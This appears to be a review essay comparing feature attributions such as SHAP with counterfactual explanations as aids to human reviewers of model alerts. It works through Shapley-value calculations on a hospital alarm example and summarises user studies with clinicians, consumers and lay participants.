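# Whether feature attributions or counterfactual explanations help human decision-makers more

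## How the two kinds of explanation work and what counts as help

Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations are two ways of explaining a single output of a predictive model. A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to that output. A counterfactual explanation describes a changed version of the case, usually as close to the original as possible, that would have produced a different output. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, use the example of a card payment that a bank's model flags as suspicious. An attribution might show that the foreign location added 30 points to the fraud score and the casino purchase added 12. A counterfactual would be that the model would not have flagged the same payment if it had been made in the cardholder's home country.

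Researchers disagree about which kind of explanation better helps the person who has to act on the flag, and they have studied attributions far more than counterfactuals. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) collected 82 user studies, of which 58 included attribution-style explanations and 8 included counterfactuals. The most common method was SHAP, a family of techniques that computes or estimates attributions with a formula from game theory.

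### Scores, thresholds and the person who decides

Most models of this kind output a score, such as a probability of default or a risk of cardiac arrest, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which the score triggers an action. Fernández-Loría and colleagues stress the difference between the score and the decision because the threshold comes from outside the model. A lender may accept a fairly high probability of default if the interest rate is high enough. A hospital that sets a low alarm threshold will catch more deteriorating patients but also send nurses to more false alarms.

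A case that crosses the threshold becomes an alert, and a person reviews it. The reviewer can accept the model's advice or overrule it. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

The reviewer is usually someone other than the patient, the cardholder or the loan applicant. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, sort the people around a machine-learning system into six roles, including the "executor", who makes the decision, and the "decision-subject", who is affected by it. Executors want to decide well, while decision-subjects want to know why the decision was made and often how to get a different one. These aims can conflict. An applicant who learns exactly what lowers the risk score may be able to game it, which gives the lender a reason to explain less. The roles can also be hard to assign. Tomsett and colleagues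 debated whether the doctor or the patient is the executor when a model recommends a treatment, since the patient makes the final choice.

Much of the interest in counterfactuals began with the needs of the person a decision is about. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted explanations that would help people understand a decision about them, contest it, and see what they could change to get a better result next time. A nurse reviewing an alarm doesn't need advice on how to earn a lower score, but a counterfactual may still help her judge whether the alarm is right. If the alarm would not have sounded with a normal oxygen reading, for example, the oxygen sensor is worth checking.

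A counterfactual that is useless to one person can be informative to another. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a system that warns a man he is at high risk of a heart attack, and an explanation that it would not have warned a woman with the same data. The man can't act on that explanation, but a cardiologist who doubts the warning learns that it depends on the patient's sex. The best reference values for an explanation also depend on who is asking. "Income below average" may satisfy a manager who wants to know why the system rejected a loan application, while the applicant would be better served by a comparison with similar people who got the loan.

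### How feature attribution works

The best-known attributions rest on the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how groups divide what they earn together. *Shapley values*, a set of lecture slides by Covert and Lee (2022), introduces it with the problem of how much of a company's profit to credit to each employee. The employees are the players, and any group S of them would earn some profit v(S) without the others. An employee's contribution depends on who is already there. For example, a salesperson adds little before anyone has built a product. The Shapley value therefore averages a player's added contribution over all the orders in which the players could join.

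For n players, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what i adds on joining S. The first is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three players, that share is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each group of one, and 1/3 for the group of two.

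To explain a prediction, we treat the model's inputs as the players and its output as the profit. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so absent inputs need stand-in values. These come from the baseline, the reference case or set of cases against which the attribution measures contributions. In the simplest version, v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and all the others have their baseline values. When S is empty, v(S) is the model's output for the baseline case.

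This is why the attributions add up. Pick any joining order and walk through it. The first input moves the score from the baseline to some new level, the second moves it on from there, and the last one brings it to the actual prediction. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so the steps sum to the whole distance from baseline to prediction. That holds for every order, and hence for the average over orders:

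φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = prediction − baseline score

In practice the baseline is often a whole dataset. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, starts from the average prediction the model would give if none of the inputs were known. Filling in unknown inputs with values from other people's records can create cases that make little sense, such as Covert and Lee's example of a male housewife, and the model's behavior on such cases may be arbitrary. Sampling only plausible values avoids this but is hard, because the necessary probabilities are rarely known. Computation is also a problem, because the number of groups doubles with each added input. Beyond roughly 20 inputs, software has to estimate the attributions from a sample of orders or groups.

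Lloyd Shapley published the value in 1953, deriving it from a short list of fairness conditions. Statisticians and computer scientists applied it to models several times from 2001 onward, before Lundberg and Lee made it popular with SHAP in 2017. Their main theoretical result was that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of input scores, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing input gets zero, and an input whose contribution grows never gets a lower score.

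### How a counterfactual explanation works

In the standard example from Wachter and colleagues, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earned £30,000 but would have offered it if the applicant had earned £45,000. A counterfactual explanation changes the values of some inputs, holds the rest constant, and gives the different output that results. Where a threshold turns the score into a decision, the counterfactual is the nearest case on the other side of that threshold.

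"Nearest" requires a measure of distance. Wachter and colleagues search for a changed case x′ that keeps the following sum small, where x is the original case, f the model, y′ the output they want and d the distance:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes a changed case whose output misses the target, and the second penalizes distance from the original case. They gradually raise the weight λ until the output is close enough. For d they suggest summing the changes in all inputs, each divided by that input's typical spread in the data. A change then counts as small if people commonly differ by that much, and the search tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which makes the result easier to read.

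The same model can give very different correct counterfactuals for the same person, depending on how distance is measured. In one demonstration, they trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then asked what change would lower a slightly above-average student's prediction to average. Under ordinary squared distance, the counterfactual cut the student's grade average from 3.1 to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. Under the spread-adjusted distance, the grade average stayed at 3.1 and the exam score fell from 39 to 34.

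Fernández-Loría and colleagues use a simpler definition that suits alerts. They fix a reference value for each input in advance, then look for a set of inputs where switching all of them to their reference values changes the decision but switching only some of them does not. The second condition excludes inputs that aren't needed to change the decision. Each such set is a counterfactual explanation, and a case can have several. For measured quantities, the explanation can be a point counterfactual, which gives one changed value per input (a heart rate of 95), or an interval counterfactual, which gives a range that would change the output (any heart rate under 100).

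David Martens and Foster Provost proposed counterfactual explanations for document classification in 2014. An explanation was a minimal set of words whose removal would change a document's category. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues brought the idea to a wider audience through the debate over whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation, and connected it to the philosophical notion of a "closest possible world".

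### One alarm, explained twice

Suppose a hospital ward computes a deterioration score from three yes-or-no facts:

score = 10 + 20H + 10R + 30HR + 15A

H is 1 if the heart rate is high, R is 1 if blood oxygen is low, A is 1 if the patient is old, and each is 0 otherwise. The 30HR term adds 30 points only when a high heart rate and low oxygen occur together. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 50. A patient with all three scores 85, so a nurse gets an alert.

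Take as the baseline a patient with none of the three, whose score is 10. The Shapley calculation then has six joining orders to go through:

| Joining order | Heart rate adds | Low oxygen adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, R, A | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| H, A, R | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| A, H, R | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| R, H, A | 50 | 10 | 15 |
| R, A, H | 50 | 10 | 15 |
| A, R, H | 50 | 10 | 15 |
| **Average** | **35** | **25** | **15** |

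Adding age always contributes 15 points. Adding heart rate or oxygen also contributes the 30-point joint term if the other is already included. Averaging over the possible orders splits that term evenly between the two. The attributions are 35, 25 and 15, which sum to 75, the difference between 85 and 10.

For the counterfactuals, set one input at a time to 0 and run the model again:

| Change | New score | Alarm |
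|---|---|---|
| Normal heart rate | 35 | silent |
| Normal oxygen | 45 | silent |
| Younger patient | 70 | sounds |

The alarm would not have sounded if either the heart rate or the oxygen level had been normal, so there are two counterfactual explanations. They are equally close to the actual case if every change counts as equally large. Changing heart rate and age together would also have prevented the alarm, but the change in age would be unnecessary.

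The attribution accounts for the whole score, showing the nurse that all three facts raised it and that heart rate raised it most, but it doesn't include the alarm threshold. If the hospital lowered the threshold to 40, the three numbers would stay the same, although a normal oxygen reading would no longer be enough to stop the alarm. They would also stay the same at a threshold of 75, where any one of the three changes, including the change in age, would be enough. Nor can the nurse safely use subtraction to work out whether a change would stop the alarm. Subtracting the 25 points for oxygen from 85 gives 60, which would still trigger the alarm, but the model's actual score with normal oxygen is 45.

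The counterfactuals show her at once which single readings the alarm depends on. If she suspects that the oxygen sensor is loose, she knows that a false reading from it would account for the alert. But the counterfactuals leave out age, which added 15 points to the patient's score. A young patient with the same two abnormal readings would score 70 and have exactly the same two counterfactuals, so she couldn't tell from them whether the model uses age at all. Wachter and colleagues concede that a counterfactual shows only some of the facts on which a decision depends. The counterfactuals also don't show how far above the threshold the patient is.

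Each format also reflects a hidden choice that somebody made earlier. On a geriatric ward, the natural baseline for attributions might be an old patient with normal readings, whose score is 25. Heart rate and oxygen would then keep their 35 and 25 points and age would drop to zero, though the patient and model are the same. An interface with room for only one counterfactual needs a rule for breaking the tie, and that rule determines whether the nurse looks first at the heart monitor or the oxygen sensor.

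### What "help" can mean

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, argue that an explanation has value insofar as it improves decisions on a stated task, so one must define the task first. In their example, a physician decides whether to order an invasive biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a needless biopsy scores 0, and no biopsy scores a fixed amount in between, say 0.3. The physician should therefore order the biopsy when the probability of disease is above 0.3. An explanation helps if physicians who have it score higher on average than physicians who see the same case and prediction without it. This control condition is called AI-only support.

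They then prove that a perfect reasoner who already has the inputs and the prediction, and knows how they relate to the disease, gains nothing from an explanation. This applies to both attributions and counterfactuals, because both are computed from the inputs and the prediction. If either one helps, it is because real people overlook things, misjudge them or have no time to work them out. Mathematics alone cannot show which format compensates better for these limits.

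Guo and colleagues used hospital records with chest X-rays to measure how much information each type of explanation provides on its own about the right decision. Counterfactual examples (here the most similar real patient with the opposite prediction) provided more information than SHAP scores. However, all the explanations provided far less than the patient's own data, and the ranking may not match which type helps people more.

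Few experiments on people use a payoff like the physician's. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed over 100 papers and found a long list of outcomes with no standard set. Six of them recur in comparisons of the two formats.

| Outcome | What it captures | How researchers usually measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | Whether the final decision is correct | Comparison with the known answer |
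| Appropriate reliance | Whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice | Acceptance rates, taken separately for right and wrong advice |
| Ability to predict the model | Whether people have grasped how the model behaves | Guessing its output for a new case, or finding a change that would alter the output |
| Decision time | Speed | Time per case |
| Cognitive load | Mental effort | Ratings of workload, decision or reading time, bodily signs |
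| Stated trust or satisfaction | Attitude to the system | Questionnaires |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance, 16 of which reported the accuracy of final decisions. Accuracy alone cannot show whether people relied on advice appropriately, because it does not show whether they told good advice from bad. A nurse who agrees with a correct alarm, for example, may have been persuaded by it or may have thought so already. To separate these cases, most of the 22 studies had participants decide on their own, see the advice, and then decide again. Researchers can then measure how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started out right held firm against wrong advice. An explanation that only makes the model more persuasive can easily improve the first measure and worsen the second.

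Tests of whether people can predict the model have a different weakness, because the wording of the question can favor one format. If researchers ask the nurse whether the alarm would have sounded with normal oxygen, she can read the answer off the counterfactuals, but with the attributions she may subtract and get it wrong. If they ask which fact raised the score most, the attributions contain the answer, but with the counterfactuals she has to guess between two facts. Neither result would show that she makes better decisions about patients. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared two other explanation styles and found that results from a predict-the-model task did not carry over to real decisions.

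Time and effort are ambiguous measures of help. A reviewer may decide quickly because the explanation made the case clear or because they stopped checking. High effort is a drawback on a busy shift, but it may also be a sign of careful checking. An explanation format could therefore increase cognitive load for the same reason that it helps reviewers catch the model's errors.

Questionnaires are the easiest measure to collect, but they measure decisions least directly. Lai and colleagues point out that trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, and that workload, time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people follow advice. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a survey of 97 user studies, that how well people believe they understand a model often doesn't match the understanding they can demonstrate. In experiments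 by Buçinca and colleagues, participants preferred and trusted the explanation style with which they were worse at spotting the system's mistakes.

Even on a single measure, which interface does better can depend on the setting. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that, between two versions of an advice interface, the share of correct advice that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Because the advice in that experiment was right three times out of four, the gain outweighed the loss, and the share of cases people handled correctly rose from about 62% to 67%. In alert queues, genuine alerts are often much rarer. If only one alert in ten were genuine and people followed and overrode advice at the same rates as in the experiment, the same interface change would cut the share they handled correctly from about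 46% to 40%.

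## The case for feature attribution

Supporters of feature attribution argue that a reviewer has to judge whether the evidence behind an alert is good enough. In the earlier hospital example, the nurse sees three bars worth 35, 25 and 15 points. She can scan them in seconds, and one of them shows age, which neither counterfactual mentions. If a reading had lowered the score, its bar would point the other way, so she would also see the evidence against the alarm. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), an experiment comparing several kinds of AI assistance, uses this layout for its SHAP explanations on the grounds that it lets people pick out the inputs that matter most to the model.

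The layout also resembles the way many professionals already reason. Hospitals have long used early-warning charts that add up points for each abnormal vital sign, and fraud analysts weigh suspicious details of a payment against reassuring ones. A reviewer can therefore compare the model's list with her own, while a counterfactual gives her less to compare. Chen, Liao and colleagues write in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* that people deciding whether to override a model have to reconcile its information with their intuition, which may come from domain knowledge, practice or pattern recognition. If the nurse knows that the patient has just climbed a flight of stairs, she has reason to doubt an alarm that rests mainly on heart rate. If age had the longest bar, she might suspect that the model was just flagging old people.

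All this depends on people reading the scores correctly and knowing enough to question them.

### What clinicians preferred

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed attributions and counterfactuals to 39 participants from two American university health systems: 21 nurses, 17 physicians and one person who gave no role. The model being explained estimates the risk that a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. It uses 55 inputs, many of them tracked over time, and the researchers trained it on 284,302 hospital admissions.

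They built five synthetic patients by taking real records from the riskiest 5% and altering some values to raise the risk further. A clinician on the team checked that the results were realistic. Participants learned that the model had flagged the patient, looked through a table of 13 inputs, and ranked the five that they thought pointed most strongly to danger. They then saw three explanations of the same prediction, one at a time and in random order:

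- The attribution came from Integrated Gradients, a method that moves all inputs gradually from a baseline to their actual values and credits each with its share of the change in output. The baseline was the median of 100 randomly chosen training cases.
- The counterfactual replaced as few inputs as possible with values from other patients until the risk fell below the top 5%.
- The rule gave a set of conditions, such as a respiratory rate above 20, that were enough to keep the patient in the top 5% almost regardless of the other inputs.

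After each explanation, participants could revise their ranking. They also rated, from −2 to +2, how much they agreed that the explanation had increased their trust in the prediction, that it had increased their understanding of the model, and that they understood the explanation.

| Average per case | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule | Attribution's lead over counterfactual, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
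| Trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Understanding of the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| Inputs moved in the ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.31 |

The adjusted figures account for the order of the explanations, the case and the participant's background. All four leads are statistically significant, but those in the ratings are small, at about a fifth of one step on the scale. The written comments differed more sharply. Fifteen of the 24 comments on attributions were positive and 5 negative, while 4 of the 23 on counterfactuals were positive and 15 negative. Brown and colleagues recommend that hospitals use attributions as the main format and the others as supplements.

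In their other answers, 18 of the 39 clinicians wanted to see several formats together, and 15 of those 18 included counterfactuals, the same number that included attributions. Thirty of the 39 wanted only the top few inputs in an attribution, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that attributions show all the evidence. A display can show everything for an alarm with three inputs, but with 55, somebody has to decide where to cut the list, and the reader cannot see what was left out.

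The closing questionnaire asked for one overall rating of each format. In these ratings, only the lead in self-reported influence, meaning how much people said an explanation had changed which inputs they thought important, remained significant. The other leads may still have existed. The estimated lead in trust grew to 0.24, but it was less certain because each participant gave one answer per format instead of five.

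A bigger problem is that nobody in the experiment made a decision about a patient. Three of the four measures in the table are self-reports. The fourth counts how many inputs people moved, but not whether the new ranking was better. It also favors attributions, because an attribution is close to a ranking of inputs by importance, while a counterfactual doesn't show which of its changes matters most. And since all five patients were at high risk by design, the experiment contained no false alarms, so it couldn't show whether attributions helped clinicians judge alerts or just persuaded them to accept them.

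The comparison was also somewhat uneven. The attribution display included the five highest-scoring inputs plus any others in the counterfactual or the rule. It showed 5.6 inputs on average, against 3.8 for the counterfactual. The counterfactuals were also relatively demanding. One changed heart rate, respiratory rate, blood pressure and the amount of oxygen given all at once, which is harder for a clinician to check at the bedside than "the alarm would not have sounded with a normal oxygen reading". Patients closer to the threshold might have had simpler counterfactuals.

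The results also do not transfer directly to SHAP. Like SHAP, Integrated Gradients measures contributions from a baseline, but it divides up joint effects differently. The researchers rescaled its scores to standard deviations before displaying them, so participants could compare the bars but could not add them up to get the patient's risk.

Ratings like these can also be a poor guide to usefulness. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested whether five explanation methods helped people predict a model's behavior on new inputs, and found that people's ratings did not predict which explanations helped. But attributions produced one of the study's only two clear successes. LIME, which scores features by fitting a simple linear model to the predictions around a case, improved people's predictions on tabular data.

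### Consumers and the pull of positive reasons

The preference for attributions extends beyond hospitals. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, expected it on psychological grounds. People tend to test an idea by looking for cases where it holds, and they find it easier to think about what is true than about what is not. A list of reasons for a decision fits these tendencies, while a counterfactual describes when the decision would not have happened. The prediction is notable because one of the researchers, David Martens, had helped introduce counterfactual explanations seven years earlier.

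The team adapted a market research method in which people choose between products that differ in several features at once, using explanations in place of products. Participants read about a consumer who had seen an online advertisement or applied for a loan, and chose which of two explanations that person would prefer. One explanation was always a counterfactual, and the other was a ranked list of inputs, either one-sided (only inputs that favored the decision) or two-sided (also inputs that counted against it). The explanations also varied in length and specificity, so the researchers could estimate the appeal of each property separately.

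In the first study, 216 people answered questions about advertisements and loan refusals. For advertisements, they clearly preferred one-sided lists to counterfactuals and two-sided lists, which were about equally unpopular. For loan refusals, they showed no significant preference among the formats.

A second study, with 960 people, examined granted and refused loans separately. When the bank had granted the loan, respondents preferred both kinds of list to the counterfactual. For a small loan to buy a laptop, the estimates imply that a respondent with average preferences would choose a two-sided list over an equally long and specific counterfactual about six times in seven. When the bank had refused the loan, this preference disappeared for both laptop loans and mortgages. Ramon and colleagues had predicted that counterfactuals would do relatively better after a refusal, because they then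 describe how to get the loan.

Consumers generally preferred explanations with six inputs to those with three, which gives some support for a fuller list. The clinicians wanted "the top few" inputs, but they also saw about six, so the two groups may want a similar number. The case for showing evidence on both sides is weaker, since people liked two-sided lists for granted loans but not for advertisements.

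It is doubtful how far these findings apply to professional reviewers. The respondents imagined themselves as the person the decision was about, and even then they chose on behalf of a fictional consumer, whereas a nurse responding to an alarm or an analyst reviewing a flagged payment is dealing with bad news about someone else. The formats also differed in presentation as well as logic. As Ramon and colleagues acknowledge, the lists were more visual and had numerical weights, while the counterfactuals were text with a double negative, so some respondents may simply have preferred a chart.

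### When the reader knows the subject

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, tested how explanations affect people's judgments. They asked 782 participants to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and 561 others to predict whether the main kind of tree in an area of forest was spruce or fir. In each of 32 cases, participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction, and then made a final choice. A control group saw only the model's prediction, while the others also saw one of four kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals and "feature contributions", the researchers' term for attributions.

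*Are Explanations Helpful?* judged each explanation by whether it improved people's understanding of the model, helped them notice when the model was uncertain, and brought their trust closer to what the model deserved, which is close to appropriate reliance. On the forest task, many of the explanations met none of these criteria. On the reoffending task, attributions met more of them than the other kinds of explanation, and counterfactuals did not seem to improve the calibration of trust. The journal version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, extended the work to three experiments and to models of differing complexity. Attributions kept their advantage on the more familiar task even when the model was complex.

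This is better evidence for attributions than the clinicians' ratings are, because it shows how people used right and wrong advice. It also fits the argument that attributions help people by letting them compare the model's ranking of factors with their own. Someone who has views on why people reoffend can notice that the model gives great weight to age and little to past convictions, and adjust their trust in it. Someone who knows nothing about forests has no ranking of their own to compare with the model's.

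However, participants' knowledge was self-reported. In a pilot study, 83% said they knew more about reoffending than about forest cover, but having opinions about crime is very different from having a judge's training. The two tasks also differed in their data and in the model's behavior, not only in familiarity. To isolate the effect of knowledge, researchers would have to give experts and novices the same cases. Until they do, it is a reasonable guess, supported mainly by these experiments, that attributions help people who know the subject.

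### What people read off a Shapley chart

Even an expert can compare her judgment with the model's only if she reads the chart correctly. SHAP software can plot the same numbers in several ways. A bar chart gives each input a bar, which points right if the input raised the prediction and left if it lowered it. A waterfall plot places the bars end to end, from the baseline score to the prediction. A force plot puts them all on one line, with the inputs that raised the prediction on one side and those that lowered it on the other.

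The more elaborate graphics have the advantage of showing how the contributions add up. *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps. In two online experiments, a total of 546 people looked at explanations of predicted house prices in Boston. Each saw two of the three graphics and answered nine questions about each graphic, covering which inputs mattered most, whether they raised or lowered the predicted price, and the combined effect of several inputs.

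Waterfall plots did no better than bar charts overall, even on the questions about adding up. They did slightly better than bar charts when people saw them second, possibly because of practice. Force plots did worse in the first experiment, where they roughly halved the odds of answering a basic question correctly. In the second experiment, the researchers changed the colors and reading direction of the waterfall and force plots, but this had little effect on scores. The researchers tentatively recommend the plain bar chart.

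How well participants scored matters more for the reviewer than which graphic scored best. The regression estimates from the first experiment imply that a typical participant with a bar chart answered about 87% of the basic questions correctly, but fewer than half of those about direction or combined effects. Participants who knew more about AI found the graphics more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

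Collaris and colleagues asked participants what would happen to the predicted price if a certain input increased, and 91% wrongly answered either that it would rise or that it would fall. A Shapley value doesn't show which will happen, because a further increase could push the price either way. The researchers suspect that people fell back on common sense, reasoning for example that more crime must mean a lower price. If so, the participants used their knowledge of the subject to fill in what the chart left out, and mistook the result for knowledge of the model. The habit of comparison that supporters of attributions count on can produce this mistake.

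A waterfall plot can encourage a similar error. If we draw the nurse's alarm with the smallest contribution first, the bars climb from 10 to 25 with age, to 50 with low oxygen, and to 85 with heart rate. A patient with only the first two factors would score 35, but the plot makes them look sufficient to set off the alarm, which sounds at 50. This is because the bar for oxygen includes half of its joint effect with heart rate, which the chart cannot show.

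### Charts, words and simpler scores

British general practitioners who saw a chart of input weights for QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer, did not trust the algorithm more or use it more. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) later tested whether a simpler kind of attribution, or a description in words, would do better. The participants, 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, read about fictitious patients with possible stomach or gullet cancer.

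The simpler kind was Occlusion-1, which switches one input at a time to its baseline value and scores that input by the change in the prediction. For the nurse's alarm, this gives 50 points to heart rate, 40 to oxygen and 15 to age, where the Shapley values were 35, 25 and 15. The nurse can now subtract any one score from 85 to get the model's actual score with that input at its baseline, so with normal oxygen it would be 45. But the three scores sum to 105, although the patient is only 75 points above the baseline, because the joint effect of heart rate and oxygen is counted in full for both. In one of the cancer cases, six such scores sum to about 108 percentage points for a patient whose total risk was 31.9%.

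Each participant saw SHAP charts and one version of Occlusion-1, either as a chart or as short sentences. Both groups felt they understood the sentences better than the SHAP charts, by 0.80 points on a 0-to-10 scale among the public and 0.67 among the students. Neither group felt they understood one kind of chart significantly better than the other. The public trusted the sentences more than the SHAP charts, while the students trusted the Occlusion-1 charts more than the SHAP charts. Using sentences seems to have mattered at least as much as using the simpler calculation, but the experiment can't fully separate the two effects because it didn't present SHAP explanations in sentences.

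Participants found it easier to feel that they understood an explanation than to know what its numbers meant. Most could find the top input, with 72% of the public and 86% of the students getting it right for at least three of their four patients. Rago and colleagues then asked them which of four descriptions of a score was correct. For SHAP, both groups did about as well as chance. For Occlusion-1, only the students did reliably better than chance, and they were right only about four times in ten. The test was hard, since the correct description of a SHAP score was rather abstract and one of the wrong ones, "the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature", is what many people would assume.

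A reviewer who only wants to know where to look first may not need to know exactly what an attribution score means. She does need to know if she wants to judge how much of the alert would remain after she discounts a doubtful reading. Occlusion-1 gives her that information in one sentence, for example that difficulty swallowing raised a patient's risk by about 31 points compared with having none. Rago and colleagues left out a SHAP version because SHAP scores are averages over many combinations of inputs, and they could not find wording that was both accurate and manageable for readers.

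## The case for counterfactuals

The Occlusion-1 sentence about difficulty swallowing is almost a counterfactual. It leaves out only whether the alert would still have gone off if the patient had swallowed normally. People who favor counterfactual explanations think this is what a reviewer most needs to know.

### Why this outcome and not another

The psychological argument owes most to Tim Miller's review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which brought findings from philosophy and psychology to the researchers who build explanation software. Miller mainly argues that people ask for explanations with a contrast in mind. "Why P?" usually means "why P rather than Q?", where Q, the foil, is what they expected. A nurse who thought her patient was stable wants to know why the alarm sounded when she expected silence, not a full account of the 85 points. "It would have stayed silent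 with normal oxygen" answers that directly.

Miller also found that people rarely expect a complete list of causes. In a shorter paper, *Explainable AI* (2017), Miller and co-authors borrow the philosopher Peter Lipton's observation that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a request for all the causes, because only the differences between the two cases matter. On this view, it is fine that the nurse's counterfactuals leave out age, since a younger patient with the same readings would also have set off the alarm.

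Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, review psychological research on how people understand counterfactual statements. In an eye-tracking study, people who heard a causal statement looked at a single picture, while people who heard a counterfactual looked at several, as if they had both the facts and the alternative in mind. People also draw certain difficult inferences more readily from counterfactuals than from factual statements. But thinking about two possibilities takes effort, and when people reflect on an imagined bad event, they come up with twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual ones. Byrne (2019), in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, cautions that some counterfactuals help people understand much less than others.

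The contrastive theory favors counterfactuals less clearly than it seems to, because an attribution also has a foil, the baseline. The nurse's attributions explain why this patient scored 85 rather than the baseline's 10. If she wants to know why this patient scored higher than the man in the next bed, an attribution with his data as the baseline answers her question better than a counterfactual about the alarm. So the theory supports using whatever foil the reviewer has in mind. For an alert, that foil is plausibly "no alert", but Miller drew mostly on research into how people explain events to each other, not on what nurses or fraud analysts ask about a model.

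### A large score that cannot change the decision

Fernández-Loría and colleagues have a logical argument that doesn't depend on what people like or expect. An input can have a large SHAP value and still be unable to change what the system does. In their simplest example, a system has three yes-or-no inputs and acts when this score reaches 1:

score = x₁ + x₂ + 10x₁x₃ + 10x₂x₃

All three inputs are 1, so the score is 22. Changing x₃ has no effect on the decision, even though the Shapley values make x₃ look like the main reason for it. Those values are 6, 6 and 10 against a baseline in which all three inputs are 0. If we set only x₃ to 0, the score is still 2, which is more than enough. Changing x₃ along with other inputs makes no difference either, because whatever the value of x₃, the score is at least 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1, and 0 if both are 0. The only counterfactual explanation is to change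 x₁ and x₂ together.

We can calculate Shapley values for the decision instead of the score, counting 1 when the system acts and 0 when it doesn't. This correctly gives x₃ no credit and splits the credit evenly between x₁ and x₂, but it doesn't show that both must change to reverse the decision. The nurse's alarm gets the same values, with one half each for heart rate and oxygen and zero for age, even though a single normal reading would silence it.

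Fernández-Loría and colleagues found the same problem with real loan data. Using most of a set of 71,938 three-year loans from the peer lending platform Lending Club, they trained a model to predict default from 12 inputs, then simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 23%. For one refused application, they allowed only the loan amount and the applicant's income to vary. Each had a SHAP value of 0.5 for the decision, and replacing either one with its average would have reversed the refusal. They then made the lender stricter by lowering the threshold by 2.5 percentage points. The applicant would have needed both a smaller loan and a higher income, but the SHAP values were both still 0.5. A loan officer who learned that the applicant's income was really about average could tell from the counterfactuals, but not from the SHAP values, whether the correction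 would reverse the refusal.

The counterfactuals depend on the replacement values. When the team used averages as replacements and allowed all 12 inputs to change, the same refusal had 15 counterfactual explanations, the first of which was that the loan was too large. When they instead replaced each input with the value they would expect for a similar approved applicant, the only explanation was that the applicant earned about $33,000 less than expected. An officer who saw only the first of the 15 explanations would therefore question the size of the loan rather than the applicant's income.

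The argument also assumes that a reviewer mainly wants to know why the system acted, but she has to judge whether it was right to act. An input can be informative about that even if it could not have changed the outcome. In the three-input example, removing x₃ lowers the score from 22 to 2. A fraud analyst with a long queue might well want to know that a payment scored 22 rather than 2, and why. The argument is only about the information in an explanation, so it takes experiments to find out whether people use it.

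### Predicting who is over the limit

Warren and colleagues ran such an experiment with a simulated app that classifies people as over or under the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applied a standard formula to five inputs: units of alcohol, body weight, length of the drinking period, gender, and whether the stomach was full. The 127 participants judged 40 cases one at a time. After each answer they saw the app's decision, worded differently for each group. One group read counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 5, and another read causal explanations, such as that John was over the limit because he drank 5 units. The control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged another 40 cases without feedback or explanations.

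| Average per group | Counterfactual | Causal | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, both phases | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction (8 to 40) | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust (8 to 40) | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group, while the causal group did not differ significantly from either. The gaps were small, with the counterfactual group getting about two more answers in 40 right than the control group. Half of the cases were over the limit, so guessing would score about 50%. Accuracy depended more on which input a question was about than on the explanation. All groups did better on gender and stomach fullness, which have only two possible values, than on weight or drinking time. Warren and colleagues suggest that software should use counterfactuals about two-valued inputs where possible.

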